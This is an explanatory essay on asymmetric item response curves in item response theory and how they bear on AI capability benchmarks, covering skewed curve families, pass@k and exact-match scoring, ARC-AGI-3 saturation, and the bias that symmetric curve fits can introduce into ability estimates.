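# Asymmetric item response curves and AI capability benchmarks

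## Item response curves, floors and ceilings

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability from which questions they answer correctly. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, developed it for school and aptitude tests. Researchers now also apply it to AI models, treating each AI model as a test-taker and a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) as the test. Each question or task, marked right or wrong, is called an item, and the person or AI model answering it is called a respondent.

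Item response theory (IRT) starts with a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, shows such a grid for 100 questions and 50 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Sorting the rows and columns by their totals gathers the right answers towards one corner, because the strong models solve almost everything and the weak ones solve only the easy items. IRT quantifies this pattern by giving every respondent an ability, written θ, and every item an item characteristic curve (ICC), which shows the probability of a right answer at each level of ability.

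### The logistic curve and its limits

The usual curve is the two-parameter logistic, or 2PL:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the curve rises at that point. Ability has no natural zero or unit, so analysts fix both by convention, typically by scaling respondents' abilities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

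On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, a respondent at θ = 0 succeeds 18% of the time, one at θ = 1 half the time, and one at θ = 2 82% of the time. The item's floor is the stretch of the ability scale far to the left, where the curve flattens out near zero and respondents almost always fail. The ceiling is the stretch on the right where they almost always pass.

On a multiple-choice item a respondent who knows nothing still succeeds now and then. The three-parameter logistic (3PL) therefore raises the bottom of the curve to a guessing floor c:

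P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, c would be about 0.25. The four-parameter logistic (4PL) also lowers the top, to a limit d below one, because even an excellent respondent sometimes slips, or gives the right answer to an item whose answer key is wrong:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here is the same item under all three curves, with c = 0.25 and, in the last column, d = 0.95.

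| Ability θ | 2PL | 3PL | 4PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 39% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% | 82% |

### Symmetry and skew

A curve is symmetric if there is a point b on the ability scale for which, at every distance x,

P(b + x) = 1 − P(b − x)

A respondent a given distance above b then succeeds exactly as often as a respondent the same distance below b fails. The 2PL item above meets this condition, since respondents one unit above b succeed 82% of the time and those one unit below b fail 82% of the time.

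The 3PL fails this equation, but its curve is still symmetric about its own midpoint. For both the 3PL and the 4PL, P(b + x) and P(b − x) add up to the same constant for every x (1 + c for the 3PL, c + d for the 4PL), and only the curve's limits have changed. Feuerstahler, Verkuilen and Setti propose defining symmetry through the curve's first derivative, or slope. A 3PL curve has the same slope at equal distances on either side of b, so by this definition guessing raises the curve without making it asymmetric.

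Skew is a different kind of departure, in which the curve rises faster on one side of its 50% point than on the other. Three curves can cross 50% at the same ability and each take about 4.1 units of ability to climb from 5% to 95%, yet differ in skew. The symmetric curve covers half of that distance on each side of the crossing point. The positively skewed curve climbs from 5% to 50% in only 1.5 units and takes another 2.6 to reach 95%, so it leaves the floor abruptly and nears the ceiling slowly. The negatively skewed curve does the reverse, taking 2.6 units to climb from 5% to 50% and another 1.5 to reach 95%.

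The distances for negative skew come from the complementary log-log curve, 1 − exp(−exp(θ − b)), and those for positive skew come from its mirror image. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) builds its method on the complementary log-log curve. Other curves have an adjustable skew, such as the logistic positive exponent (LPE) model, which raises a logistic curve to a power. Traditional IRT uses none of these curves and assumes symmetry, which Wallin and Huang call mathematically convenient but often in conflict with how people respond.

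### From answers to an ability estimate

Suppose the curves are known and a new model has answered some items. IRT assumes local independence, which means that among respondents of the same ability, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. The probability of a whole pattern of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the model's ability is the θ that makes this product largest.

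For example, a model takes three items, all with a = 1.5 and with difficulties 0, 1 and 2. It solves the first two and fails the third. The probability of this pattern is 0.09 for a respondent at θ = 0, 0.33 at θ = 1, 0.39 at θ = 2 and 0.17 at θ = 3. It peaks at 0.42 when θ is about 1.62, which is the estimate of the model's ability.

Under the 2PL, a right answer pulls the ability estimate up with strength a(1 − P), and a wrong answer pulls it down with strength aP. The estimate is the ability at which the total upward and downward pulls are equal. If every item has the same discrimination a, the estimate depends only on the number of right answers, which Stanford AIMS Lab proves for the Rasch model. If discriminations differ, steeper items count for more. Anyone who treats accuracy as all the evidence about ability therefore tacitly assumes equal discriminations.

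By the same arithmetic, an item at its ceiling is nearly useless. If a respondent with a 99% chance of success succeeds, the estimate moves by only 0.01a, since a somewhat weaker or much stronger respondent would have succeeded too. A failure by a respondent with a 1% chance of success is just as uninformative. Averaged over both outcomes, one answer carries a²P(1 − P) of information, which is about 25 times as large at P = 50% as at P = 99%. A guessing floor further reduces the information from weak respondents, because luck can explain their right answers.

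An item that a respondent has a 99% chance of passing is nearly useless on average, but if the respondent fails it, the failure pushes the ability estimate down with strength 0.99a, about a hundred times as hard as a success would have pushed it up. How much a surprising result should move the estimate depends on the exact shape of the curve near its ends, where symmetric and skewed curves differ most.

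If a respondent solves every item, the likelihood keeps growing as θ grows, so θ has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Analysts then need harder items or an outside assumption about plausible abilities.

Real estimates also show the loss of information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), which fits IRT curves to AI models' answers, puts the mathematical ability of MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from early 2025, at 0.46 ± 0.14, and that of mpt-30b, an open model from 2023, at −4.52 ± 0.67. Many of the paper's mathematics items are competition problems, and mpt-30b is presumably at the floor of the response curves for nearly all of those.

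### Uneven saturation

An item counts as saturated when nearly all current models answer it correctly. The October paper cites Akhtar and colleagues, who found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Saturation is usually uneven, though, and ARC-AGI-3 is a good current example.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tried each game on ten members of the public and considered only those that at least two of them could finish. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the best score among the leading AI models in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. At the beginning of May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results*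 lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

That same November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, which uses static grid puzzles. So within one month, three leading models scored at the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 and another recent model scored close to the floor. Because the three leaders were at the ceiling, their scores give little basis for ranking them.

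Some of the rise comes from the test setup. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with a standard interface that carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed a provider adapter for its perfect score.

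A change in setup can take a model's score on a single game from near zero to near the maximum. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's own software retained its reasoning. The Foundation's paper reports that Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game when researchers gave it a custom harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its moves. In another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. Item response curves must therefore treat the model and its setup together as the respondent.

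### A benchmark's score is not an item's curve

ARC-AGI-3 scores stayed flat for months and then rose steeply, but this pattern does not show that the item response curve is skewed.

This benchmark has its own scoring rule, which measures efficiency as well as completion. For each level a model completes, the scorers divide the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the model took, and square the result. A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for the level. The scorers give later levels more weight and then average over all games. A model can therefore complete many levels inefficiently and still score close to zero, and a large increase in the score need not mean an equally large increase in games finished. The horizontal axis also shows release dates, whereas an item response curve requires ability on that axis.

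The more general reason is that an average over items of mixed difficulty can rise in almost any shape, whatever the shape of the items' own curves. This applies to any benchmark, including one that reports a plain share of right answers against a well-measured ability. Suppose a benchmark has ten items with symmetric 2PL curves, all with a = 2. Seven are easy (b = −1) and three are hard (b = 2). The average score rises from 8% at θ = −2 to 62% at θ = 0, then more slowly to 72% at θ = 1, 85% at θ = 2 and 96% at θ = 3. The average leaves the floor abruptly and nears the ceiling slowly, which looks like positive skew even though none of the items is skewed. With three easy items and seven hard ones, the average would look negatively skewed instead. Evidence about skew therefore has to come from single items.

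ARC-AGI-3 offers a hint about how steep the curves for single tasks are. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need far more moves than people to solve its games. It instead observed a "more binary-like pattern", in which a leading model that has grasped the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. That would fit items whose curves climb quickly from floor to ceiling, but it doesn't show whether the climb is symmetric.

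### The curve that evaluators fit

The October 2026 paper is fairly representative of current practice. In each of four domains (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), it fits a 2PL with a fixed guessing floor to every model's answers. The floor is 1/k for a multiple-choice item with k options and zero where the model must produce the answer itself. The paper calls an item saturated if the three most capable models of the preceding half-year all solved it, which is a more mechanical rule than "nearly all current models". It then holds the items' curves fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from the unsaturated items alone.

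To test whether saturated items are still useful, the researchers looked at how the models had solved them, since scores on these items no longer separate the models. They gave a language model pairs of correct solutions and asked it which came from the more capable system. Predictions of ability based on these judgements had a mean squared error of 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones.

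All of this is measured against the IRT estimate of ability. The curves behind that estimate can vary in difficulty, in steepness and, by a fixed rule, in their floor, but not in skew. They also all rise to one, so the fit makes no allowance for a strong model slipping on an easy item. If the real curves are asymmetric, the error goes into the ability estimate itself. Wallin and Huang warn that when analysts fit a symmetric model to asymmetric data from human tests, the mismatch can be hidden in the ability scale or the items' parameters.

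Do benchmark items have symmetric curves when the respondents are AI models? If not, how inaccurate are the ability estimates, and for which models?

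## What makes a curve skewed

Many benchmark items require a model to succeed at several steps. To repair software, for example, a model has to find the fault, write a fix and avoid breaking anything else, and it fails the item if it fails at any of these. Other items allow several attempts, and a model passes if any one of them succeeds. These two kinds of requirement skew an item's curve in opposite directions, even if success at each step or attempt follows a symmetric logistic curve.

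### Every step, or any route

Psychometricians call a process conjunctive when a respondent must get every step right. *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items* (Bolt, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of long division, in which a pupil repeatedly divides, multiplies, subtracts and brings down the next digit, and a slip at any step spoils the answer.

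Suppose an item has k such steps. A respondent of ability θ succeeds at each one with probability L(θ), where L is the two-parameter logistic curve (2PL). Suppose also that the steps are independent at any given ability, as IRT assumes whole items to be. The probability of solving the item is then the product of k equal probabilities:

P(θ) = L(θ)^k

In the logistic positive exponent (LPE) model, the exponent can be any positive number ξ instead of a whole number of steps. Samejima (2000) proposed the model in *Logistic Positive Exponent Family of Models*, partly because symmetric curves can rank respondents inconsistently.

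In a disjunctive process, any one of k routes is enough. The respondent fails only if every route fails, which happens with probability (1 − L)^k, so

P(θ) = 1 − (1 − L(θ))^k

The reflected LPE model, which Bolfarine and Bazan (2010) introduced in *Bayesian Estimation of the Logistic Positive Exponent IRT Model*, uses the LPE formula for the probability of failure and subtracts the result from one to get the probability of success. Its graph is the LPE graph rotated by half a turn. A multiple-choice question can work this way, since a pupil who can't solve the problem may still know enough to rule out the wrong options. Bolt and Liao (2022), in *Item Complexity*, therefore expect positive skew where problems are complex and negative skew where guessing improves with ability.

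Skew can arise when solving an item requires success at two steps. A weak respondent with a 10% chance at each step solves the item 1% of the time, and one with a 1% chance at each step solves it 0.01% of the time. On a log scale, the chance of solving the item falls twice as fast as the chance of completing each step. A strong respondent who fails each step 1% of the time fails the item about 2% of the time. The second step roughly doubles the failure rate but doesn't change how quickly it shrinks as ability rises. The curve therefore rises from zero more abruptly than a logistic curve but approaches one at about the same pace, which gives it positive skew. An item that can be solved by either of two routes has negative skew.

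Much of the literature uses only the LPE and represents disjunctive processes with an exponent below one. This gives the right direction of skew, since an LPE curve with ξ = 0.5 is negatively skewed. But no choice of difficulty and discrimination makes that curve match the one for two alternative routes.

### When the steps are many

If each step stays as hard as before, adding steps just drives success towards zero. To find the shape of the curve for very many steps, make each step easier as their number grows, by lowering its difficulty by ln(k)/a. With x = a(θ − b), the LPE curve becomes

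L^k = (1 + exp(−x)/k)^(−k)

and as k grows this approaches exp(−exp(−x)), the negative log-log curve. For alternative routes, raise the difficulty of each by ln(k)/a instead. Success is then 1 − (1 + exp(x)/k)^(−k), which approaches 1 − exp(−exp(x)), the complementary log-log curve.

A conjunctive item's curve approaches its limit fairly quickly as the number of steps grows. At x = 0, the success rate is 50% with one step, 40.2% with five, 38.6% with ten and 36.8% in the limit.

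The two limiting curves have a fixed skew, so there is no exponent to estimate. This is much of their appeal to Shim, Bonifay and Wiedermann (2022), who note that a model with a separate skewness parameter can need 1,000 respondents or more. Their paper, *Parsimonious asymmetric item response theory modeling with the complementary log-log link*, studies a version of the complementary log-log model in which difficulty is an item's only parameter. The complementary log-log curve is steepest where the probability of success is 63.2%, compared with 50% for a logistic curve. The negative log-log curve is steepest at 36.8%. Wallin and Huang report that other researchers built an item response model on the negative log-log curve in 2024.

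The table compares how fast the families approach zero and one, with a = 1. The formulas in the second and third columns are approximations for a large distance d from b on the ability scale. The last two columns give the exact distances over which each curve climbs from 1% to 50% and from 50% to 99%.

| Curve | Success at d below b | Failure at d above b | Units from 1% to 50% | Units from 50% to 99% |
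|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (2PL) | exp(−d) | exp(−d) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| LPE, ξ = 2 | exp(−2d) | 2 exp(−d) | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| LPE, ξ = 5 | exp(−5d) | 5 exp(−d) | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Negative log-log | exp(−exp(d)) | exp(−d) | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Reflected LPE, exponent 2 | 2 exp(−d) | exp(−2d) | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Reflected LPE, exponent 5 | 5 exp(−d) | exp(−5d) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Complementary log-log | exp(−d) | exp(−exp(d)) | 4.2 | 1.9 |

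For conjunctive items, nearly all the change is in the lower half of the curve. The distance from 1% to 50% shrinks from 4.6 units to 1.9, while the distance from 50% to 99% barely changes. This kind of positively skewed curve approaches the ceiling slowly only compared with how quickly it rises from the floor.

Extra steps also make an item harder and its curve steeper. The maximum slope of an LPE curve is a(ξ/(1 + ξ))^(ξ+1), which is 0.25a for one step, 0.30a for two and 0.33a for five. An analyst who fits a 2PL to such an item will therefore see higher difficulty and discrimination, and may not suspect skew.

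### Skew from uneven noise

Two other families start from the assumption that a respondent's performance on an item is their ability plus random noise, and that they pass if the total exceeds a threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, the item's curve is symmetric too. This curve is called the normal ogive and looks almost exactly like a logistic curve.

*A skew item response model* (Bazán, Bolfarine and Branco, 2006) skews the bell curve itself to produce the skew-probit curve, which has one extra parameter for the skew. According to *Flexible Bayesian modelling in dichotomous item response theory* (2019), the skew-probit behaves much like the LPE when the skew is positive and much like the reflected LPE when it is negative.

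Molenaar's *Heteroscedastic latent trait models for dichotomous data* (2015) keeps the bell symmetric but lets its width depend on ability. In this model

P(θ) = Φ( a(θ − b) / √v(θ) ), with v(θ) = 2 / (1 + exp(−δθ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and v is the variance of the noise. If δ = 0, the variance is 1 for everyone and the curve is an ordinary normal ogive. If δ is positive, able respondents perform more erratically than weak ones. With a = 1, b = 0 and δ = 1, a respondent at θ = −2 succeeds about 0.002% of the time and one at θ = 2 fails 6.6% of the time. Both figures would be 2.3% with δ = 0. So noise that grows with ability gives positive skew, even without assuming that items involve steps.

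The families are hard to tell apart by fit alone. Bazán and colleagues found that the skew-probit fitted a mathematics test from Peruvian schools better than seven other models. Four years later, Bolfarine and Bazan reported that the LPE and its reflection seemed to fit a test of this kind best. Both results favour some skew over none, but we can't learn much from either about where the skew comes from.

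### Do complex items have skewed curves?

If steps cause skew, items that take more steps should be more positively skewed. Lee and Bolt first tested this with simulated data, in a chapter of *Quantitative Psychology Research* (2016), a conference volume edited by van der Ark, Bolt and colleagues. They generated answers to items with two alternative routes, a single step, two required steps and five required steps. Each step or route had its own normal-ogive curve, and all of them depended on the same ability. Lee and Bolt then fitted Molenaar's model, which contains no steps, and found that its skew estimates were meaningfully related to the type of item. They also ran simulations with a guessing floor of 0.2.

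Fitting Molenaar's model was a harder test than fitting the LPE would have been, because it didn't match the process that generated the data. There was also a practical reason to choose it, since the LPE's exponent is confounded with difficulty and δ is not. Still, the simulation could show only that analysts can detect the skew if the steps exist.

Lee and Bolt (2017), in *Asymmetric Item Characteristic Curves and Item Complexity*, added real test data. According to Huang, Bolt and Lyu (2024), in *Investigating item complexity as a source of cross-national DIF*, Lee and Bolt found detectably asymmetric curves for some eighth-grade mathematics items in TIMSS, an international comparison of school pupils. Wu, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference*, also found asymmetric curves in eighth-grade TIMSS mathematics, using neural networks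 to learn the curves' shapes instead of choosing a skewed family in advance.

The best evidence on steps comes from an unusual kind of multiple-choice test, which Bolt and colleagues (2018) treat as a natural experiment. A computer shows the answer options one at a time in random order, and the examinee accepts or rejects each. Accepting a wrong option or rejecting a right one fails the item. An item with one right option ends once the examinee accepts that option, though the computer may show one more to avoid giving this away. The number of steps in the same item therefore depends on chance. An examinee who meets the right option first needs only one correct judgement, while one who meets it fourth needs four.

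The data came from 648 people who took an information technology certification test. The results below are for the 54 items with one correct option.

| Judgements needed | Share of answers correct | Mean exponent ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 37% | 1.49 |
| 4 | 31% | 1.82 |

The exponent rose with the number of judgements in every item on the test. The correlation between success on an item and total test score also rose, from 0.22 to 0.40, as expected if extra steps make a curve steeper.

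Bolt and colleagues compared models using the deviance information criterion, which adds a penalty for flexibility to a measure of misfit, so lower values are better. An LPE model that kept each item's difficulty and discrimination fixed and let only the exponent vary scored 41,478. A 2PL with a separate difficulty and discrimination for each number of judgements scored 41,790. The 2PL fit slightly better before the penalty (40,682 against 40,799), but it used the equivalent of 1,108 parameters, compared with 679 for the LPE. The LPE therefore describes the effect of extra judgements on an item with fewer parameters, which is good evidence for the step story but weaker evidence that the individual curves are visibly skewed.

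A model that made ξ strictly proportional to the number of judgements scored 41,550, worse than the LPE with free exponents but better than every 2PL model. Proportionality would make the exponent for four judgements four times the exponent for one, but the average exponents differ by a factor of only 2.9.

### Scoring rules that fix the exponent

Evaluators of AI models often create the steps themselves by choosing how to combine several sampled answers into one score, whereas psychometricians have to infer the steps for human examinees.

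Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, which counts an item as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a single sample is right with probability L(θ), then pass@k follows the reflected LPE curve with an exponent of exactly k. A stricter rule, which evaluators use to measure reliability, requires all k samples to be right. It gives the LPE curve with ξ = k. Independence is unusually easy to defend here. The software draws each sample afresh from the same model and the same prompt, so one sample's success has no influence on the next. (With settings that make the model's output deterministic, all k samples are identical and the exponent is 1 whatever k is.)

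Take one item and two models, with single-sample success rates of 50% and 90%.

| Scoring rule | Model with L = 0.5 | Model with L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50% | 90% |
| Any of 5 right | 96.9% | 99.999% |
| Any of 10 right | 99.9% | over 99.999% |
| All 5 right | 3.1% | 59.0% |
| All 10 right | 0.1% | 34.9% |

Both models are at the item's ceiling under the any-of-10 rule, so the item provides almost no information about which is better. Under the all-10 rule, the weaker model is at the floor and the stronger one is on the steep part of the curve. If the item has a = 1.5 and b = 1, like the example in the previous section, a model needs an ability of 1 for a 50% chance of success with a single sample, −0.76 with any of ten and 2.76 with all ten.

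An evaluator who combines pass@1 results from one benchmark with pass@10 results from another and fits a 2PL to all of them is fitting symmetric curves to the pass@10 items, which are skewed by construction. If the separate samples still exist, the evaluator can easily avoid this by fitting the logistic curve to them and then calculating pass@k from it. If only the combined scores survive, the evaluator can fix the exponent at k instead of estimating it.

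Exact-match scoring has a similar effect. It accepts an answer only if the whole string matches the reference. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an answer of n tokens needs n correct choices in a row. A 100-token answer is entirely correct 0.6% of the time at 95% accuracy per token, 37% of the time at 99%, and 90% of the time at 99.9%.

When errors are rare, the chance of a perfect answer is close to exp(−m), where m is the expected number of wrong tokens. If m shrinks exponentially as ability rises, this chance follows the negative log-log curve.

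Real answers only resemble this. The probability of a perfect string is always the product of each token's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were, but those chances are far from equal. In a worked calculation, a few tokens involve hard decisions and the rest follow almost automatically, so the effective exponent for a 100-token answer may be much closer to the number of hard decisions than to 100.

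This arithmetic was central to a dispute about earlier language models. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small models and then appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by how many tokens would need changing, instead of by all-or-nothing accuracy, performance improved smoothly with model size. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, then found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. Scoring rules therefore explain some of the sudden rises but probably not all of them. An exact-match rule does produce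 this kind of sudden rise from the floor, but both papers plotted performance against properties of the models, such as size or training loss, rather than estimated ability, so neither measured skew in the sense used here.

### An exponent is not a count of steps

The step explanation assumes that all steps are equally hard, equally discriminating and independent, which is rarely plausible outside a scoring rule. Similarly, Wu and colleagues consider models in which an item requires several separate skills and strength in one can't make up for a lack of another. The LPE matches such a model only if each respondent is equally good at every skill and the item discriminates equally on all of them.

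Unequal difficulty usually makes the skew smaller than the number of steps would suggest. For example, if an item has two steps with a = 1 and one is three units harder than the other, a respondent with a 50% chance at the hard step has a 95% chance at the easy one. The combined curve rises from 1% to 50% over 3.7 units and from 50% to 99% over 4.6. An LPE curve with the same imbalance has an exponent of about 1.5, rather than the 2 that the number of steps would suggest.

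Unequal discrimination can have the opposite effect. If two steps have the same difficulty but slopes of 2 and 0.5, both usually fail far below that difficulty, and the probability of success shrinks at a rate of 2.5, the sum of the slopes. Far above it, the steep step almost always succeeds, and the probability of failure shrinks at a rate of only 0.5, the slope of the shallow step. The curve takes 2.5 units of ability to rise from 1% to 50% and another 8.4 to reach 99%, so its upper half is 3.4 times as long as its lower half. The ratio is only 2.2 for the negative log-log curve, which is the limit of infinitely many equal steps. By this measure, two unequal steps can produce more skew than any number of equal ones. This fits another of Lee and Bolt's findings, which Huang and colleagues report, that the size of the asymmetry depends on how much the steps vary in discrimination and that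 two steps can be enough for a marked effect.

Dependence matters most for AI models, and it affects even pass@k. One model's samples on one item are independent, but models of the same overall ability can have very different chances of solving that item. Suppose half the models at some ability solve an item 90% of the time, perhaps because they saw something like it in training, and the other half solve it 10% of the time. The average success rate for a single sample is 50%, and if every model had that chance, all ten samples would be correct 0.1% of the time. In this mixed group, all ten are correct 17% of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.5 rather than 10. Any-of-10 success is 83% instead of 99.9%. The exponent is exactly k for a single model's probability of success on an item, but it can be much smaller in a curve fitted to many models.

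The same goes for steps within a task. If one insight is enough to complete ten steps, they behave like one step. The games in ARC-AGI-3 may work this way, since ARC Prize observed a binary-like pattern in them. If so, anyone who counted levels or moves as independent steps would expect far too much skew.

Skew can also arise in items that have no distinct steps. Liao, Bolt and Kim show in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement* that skew can appear when a test's harder items draw on a different skill from its easier ones.

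Even where this explanation is true, the data may not be enough to estimate the exponent precisely. Once the difficulty is shifted to compensate, LPE curves with exponents of 5 and 10 never differ by more than about 2.5 percentage points. Huang and colleagues warn that estimates of the exponent ξ are often confounded with the difficulty b, and that freely estimating an exponent for every item is often unworkable. They instead fit ordinary 2PL curves to the other items and try several fixed exponents on the one under study. If an exponent of, for example, 15 removes an apparent difference in how that item works across countries, they suggest rereading the item to see whether it really is complex.

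## How a wrong curve shape biases ability estimates

Suppose that some benchmark items have skewed curves and that an analyst fits the usual 2PL to them anyway. The ability estimates may then be biased, meaning that they err in a consistent direction instead of scattering around the right value. Whether this matters depends on four conditions:

1. The items are skewed on the ability scale that the analyst uses.
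2. The curves that the analyst fits can only be symmetric.
3. The errors from single items don't cancel when many items go into one estimate.
4. The result that the analyst reports, such as a ranking or a rate of progress, is sensitive to whatever error is left.

Anyone who fits a 2PL meets the condition about symmetry. Each of the other conditions can fail.

### How much each answer counts

The 2PL's rule for how hard each answer pulls on the ability estimate, a(1 − P) upwards or aP downwards, works for any smooth curve if a weight w(θ) takes the place of a:

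w(θ) = P′(θ) / (P(θ)(1 − P(θ)))

Here P′ is the slope of the curve. Robitzsch (2022), in *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data*, uses these weights to compare the scoring rules that different curves imply. A 2PL curve has the slope aP(1 − P), so its weight is a at every ability. For the LPE model, where P is a logistic curve L raised to the power ξ, the weight is

w(θ) = ξa(1 − L) / (1 − L^ξ)

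With ξ = 2, this simplifies to 2a/(1 + L), which falls from 2a for respondents far below the item to a for those far above it. With ξ = 0.5, it becomes 0.5a(1 + √L), which rises from 0.5a to a. The table gives the weights for a = 1.

| Curve | Weight 2 units below b | Weight at b | Weight 2 units above b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (2PL) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LPE, ξ = 2 | 1.79 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
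| LPE, ξ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Negative log-log | 7.39 | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| Complementary log-log | 1.07 | 1.58 | 7.39 |

A positively skewed item therefore counts most for respondents who find it hard. Weak respondents almost never solve such an item, so a success is strong evidence that the respondent isn't weak. On the negative log-log curve, a success by someone three units below b pulls the estimate up about 20 times as hard as it would on a logistic curve. On the complementary log-log curve, a strong respondent's failure pulls the estimate down much harder than it would on a logistic curve. Feuerstahler and colleagues likewise find that asymmetry changes the reward and penalty for answers at different levels of ability. They argue that asymmetry is a basic property of an item, like difficulty and discrimination, and propose measuring it with the quantiles of the curve.

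A two-item test shows how much the weights can matter. Both items have a = 1, but one is easy (b = −2) and the other hard (b = 2). Two respondents each get one item right, and the table gives their maximum-likelihood estimates.

| Answers | 2PL | LPE, ξ = 2 | LPE, ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy right, hard wrong | 0 | 0.92 | −0.99 |
| Hard right, easy wrong | 0 | 2.05 | −2.51 |

The 2PL gives the two respondents the same ability estimate. The respondent who solved the hard item has an estimate 1.1 units higher than the other's with ξ = 2, but 1.5 units lower with ξ = 0.5.

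Some of the movement in the table comes from changes in item difficulty rather than in weights. Squaring a logistic curve makes the item harder, so the 50% point of an item with ξ = 2 is 0.88 above its b, while with ξ = 0.5 it is 1.10 below. If the items are moved so that their 50% points are back at −2 and 2, the respondent who solved only the easy item gets 0.04 with ξ = 2 and 0.11 with ξ = 0.5, both close to zero. The one who solved only the hard item gets 1.17 and −1.41. So the choice of curve changes the estimate greatly only when the set of answers is surprising. The example is extreme, since under the 2PL a respondent at θ = 0 has a 1.4% chance of solving the hard item and failing the easy one, and a few surprising answers have less influence on a long test.

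### Samejima's complaint about order

Samejima objected to how symmetric curves order respondents. Her main target was the normal ogive, the symmetric curve based on the bell curve. Its weight is lowest where the chance of success is 50% and grows towards both ends. With a = 1, the weight is 1.60 at the 50% point and 2.43 two units to either side.

Under the normal-ogive model, whether solving a hard item gives a higher ability estimate than solving an easy one can depend on the response to a third item. For example, with three items that have a = 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, a respondent who solves only the hard item gets an estimate of −0.36, while one who solves only the easy item gets −0.61. If both also solve the middle item, the order reverses, and their estimates become 0.36 and 0.61, respectively.

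The LPE model has no such reversals among items with the same a and ξ. Swapping a success on an easier item for one on a harder item always raises the ability estimate when ξ is above one and always lowers it when ξ is below one. When ξ equals one, the curve is logistic and respondents who differ only by such a swap get the same estimate. Samejima describes this tie as a degenerate form of the inconsistency.

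This is a good argument against treating symmetry as the neutral choice, but a weaker one for believing that real items are skewed. Samejima wants a model to produce a consistent ordering, but a set of answers could come from normal-ogive items even if the resulting order looks awkward. Consistency also doesn't settle whether success on hard items or on easy items should count for more. That depends on the sign of the skew, which has to come from data or from knowledge of how respondents solve the items.

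### Skew depends on the scale

There is a more basic difficulty. Fixing the zero and the unit of the ability scale still leaves an analyst free to bend it. Take any item whose curve rises steadily from zero to one, and replace θ by the log-odds of solving that item:

θ* = ln( P(θ) / (1 − P(θ)) )

Respondents keep their order, and the item's curve on the new scale is exactly logistic, 1/(1 + exp(−θ*)), however skewed it was before. A single item's curve is therefore skewed only relative to other items or to a scale fixed in some other way.

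Other items limit the freedom to bend the scale. Suppose two items have negative log-log curves with a = 1, one with b = 0 and one with b = 2, and the log-odds of the first item become the new scale. The second item is not logistic on this scale, because its log-odds do not rise at a constant rate. They rise by 1.88 per unit of the new scale as the old ability goes from 1 to 2, by 1.30 from 2 to 3, and by 1.10 from 3 to 4. The second item is still positively skewed, and no other bend would make both items logistic.

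But an analyst can see this in data only if respondents are spread over the curves of both items. If every respondent is near the floor of every item, as on a new benchmark that hardly any model can do, one bend in the ability scale makes all these curves look nearly logistic. The differences in difficulty then appear as differences in steepness. Bolt and Liao warn that even systematic skew is easy to miss because the ability scale is so flexible.

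Analysts usually fix the ability scale by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution. An outside measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, could also fix it. Without such a measure, "bias" in an ability estimate can only mean that the scale is inconsistent, because there is no true number of units to compare the estimate with. For example, the same two models might be one unit apart on one set of items and 0.7 apart on a harder set, even with unlimited data.

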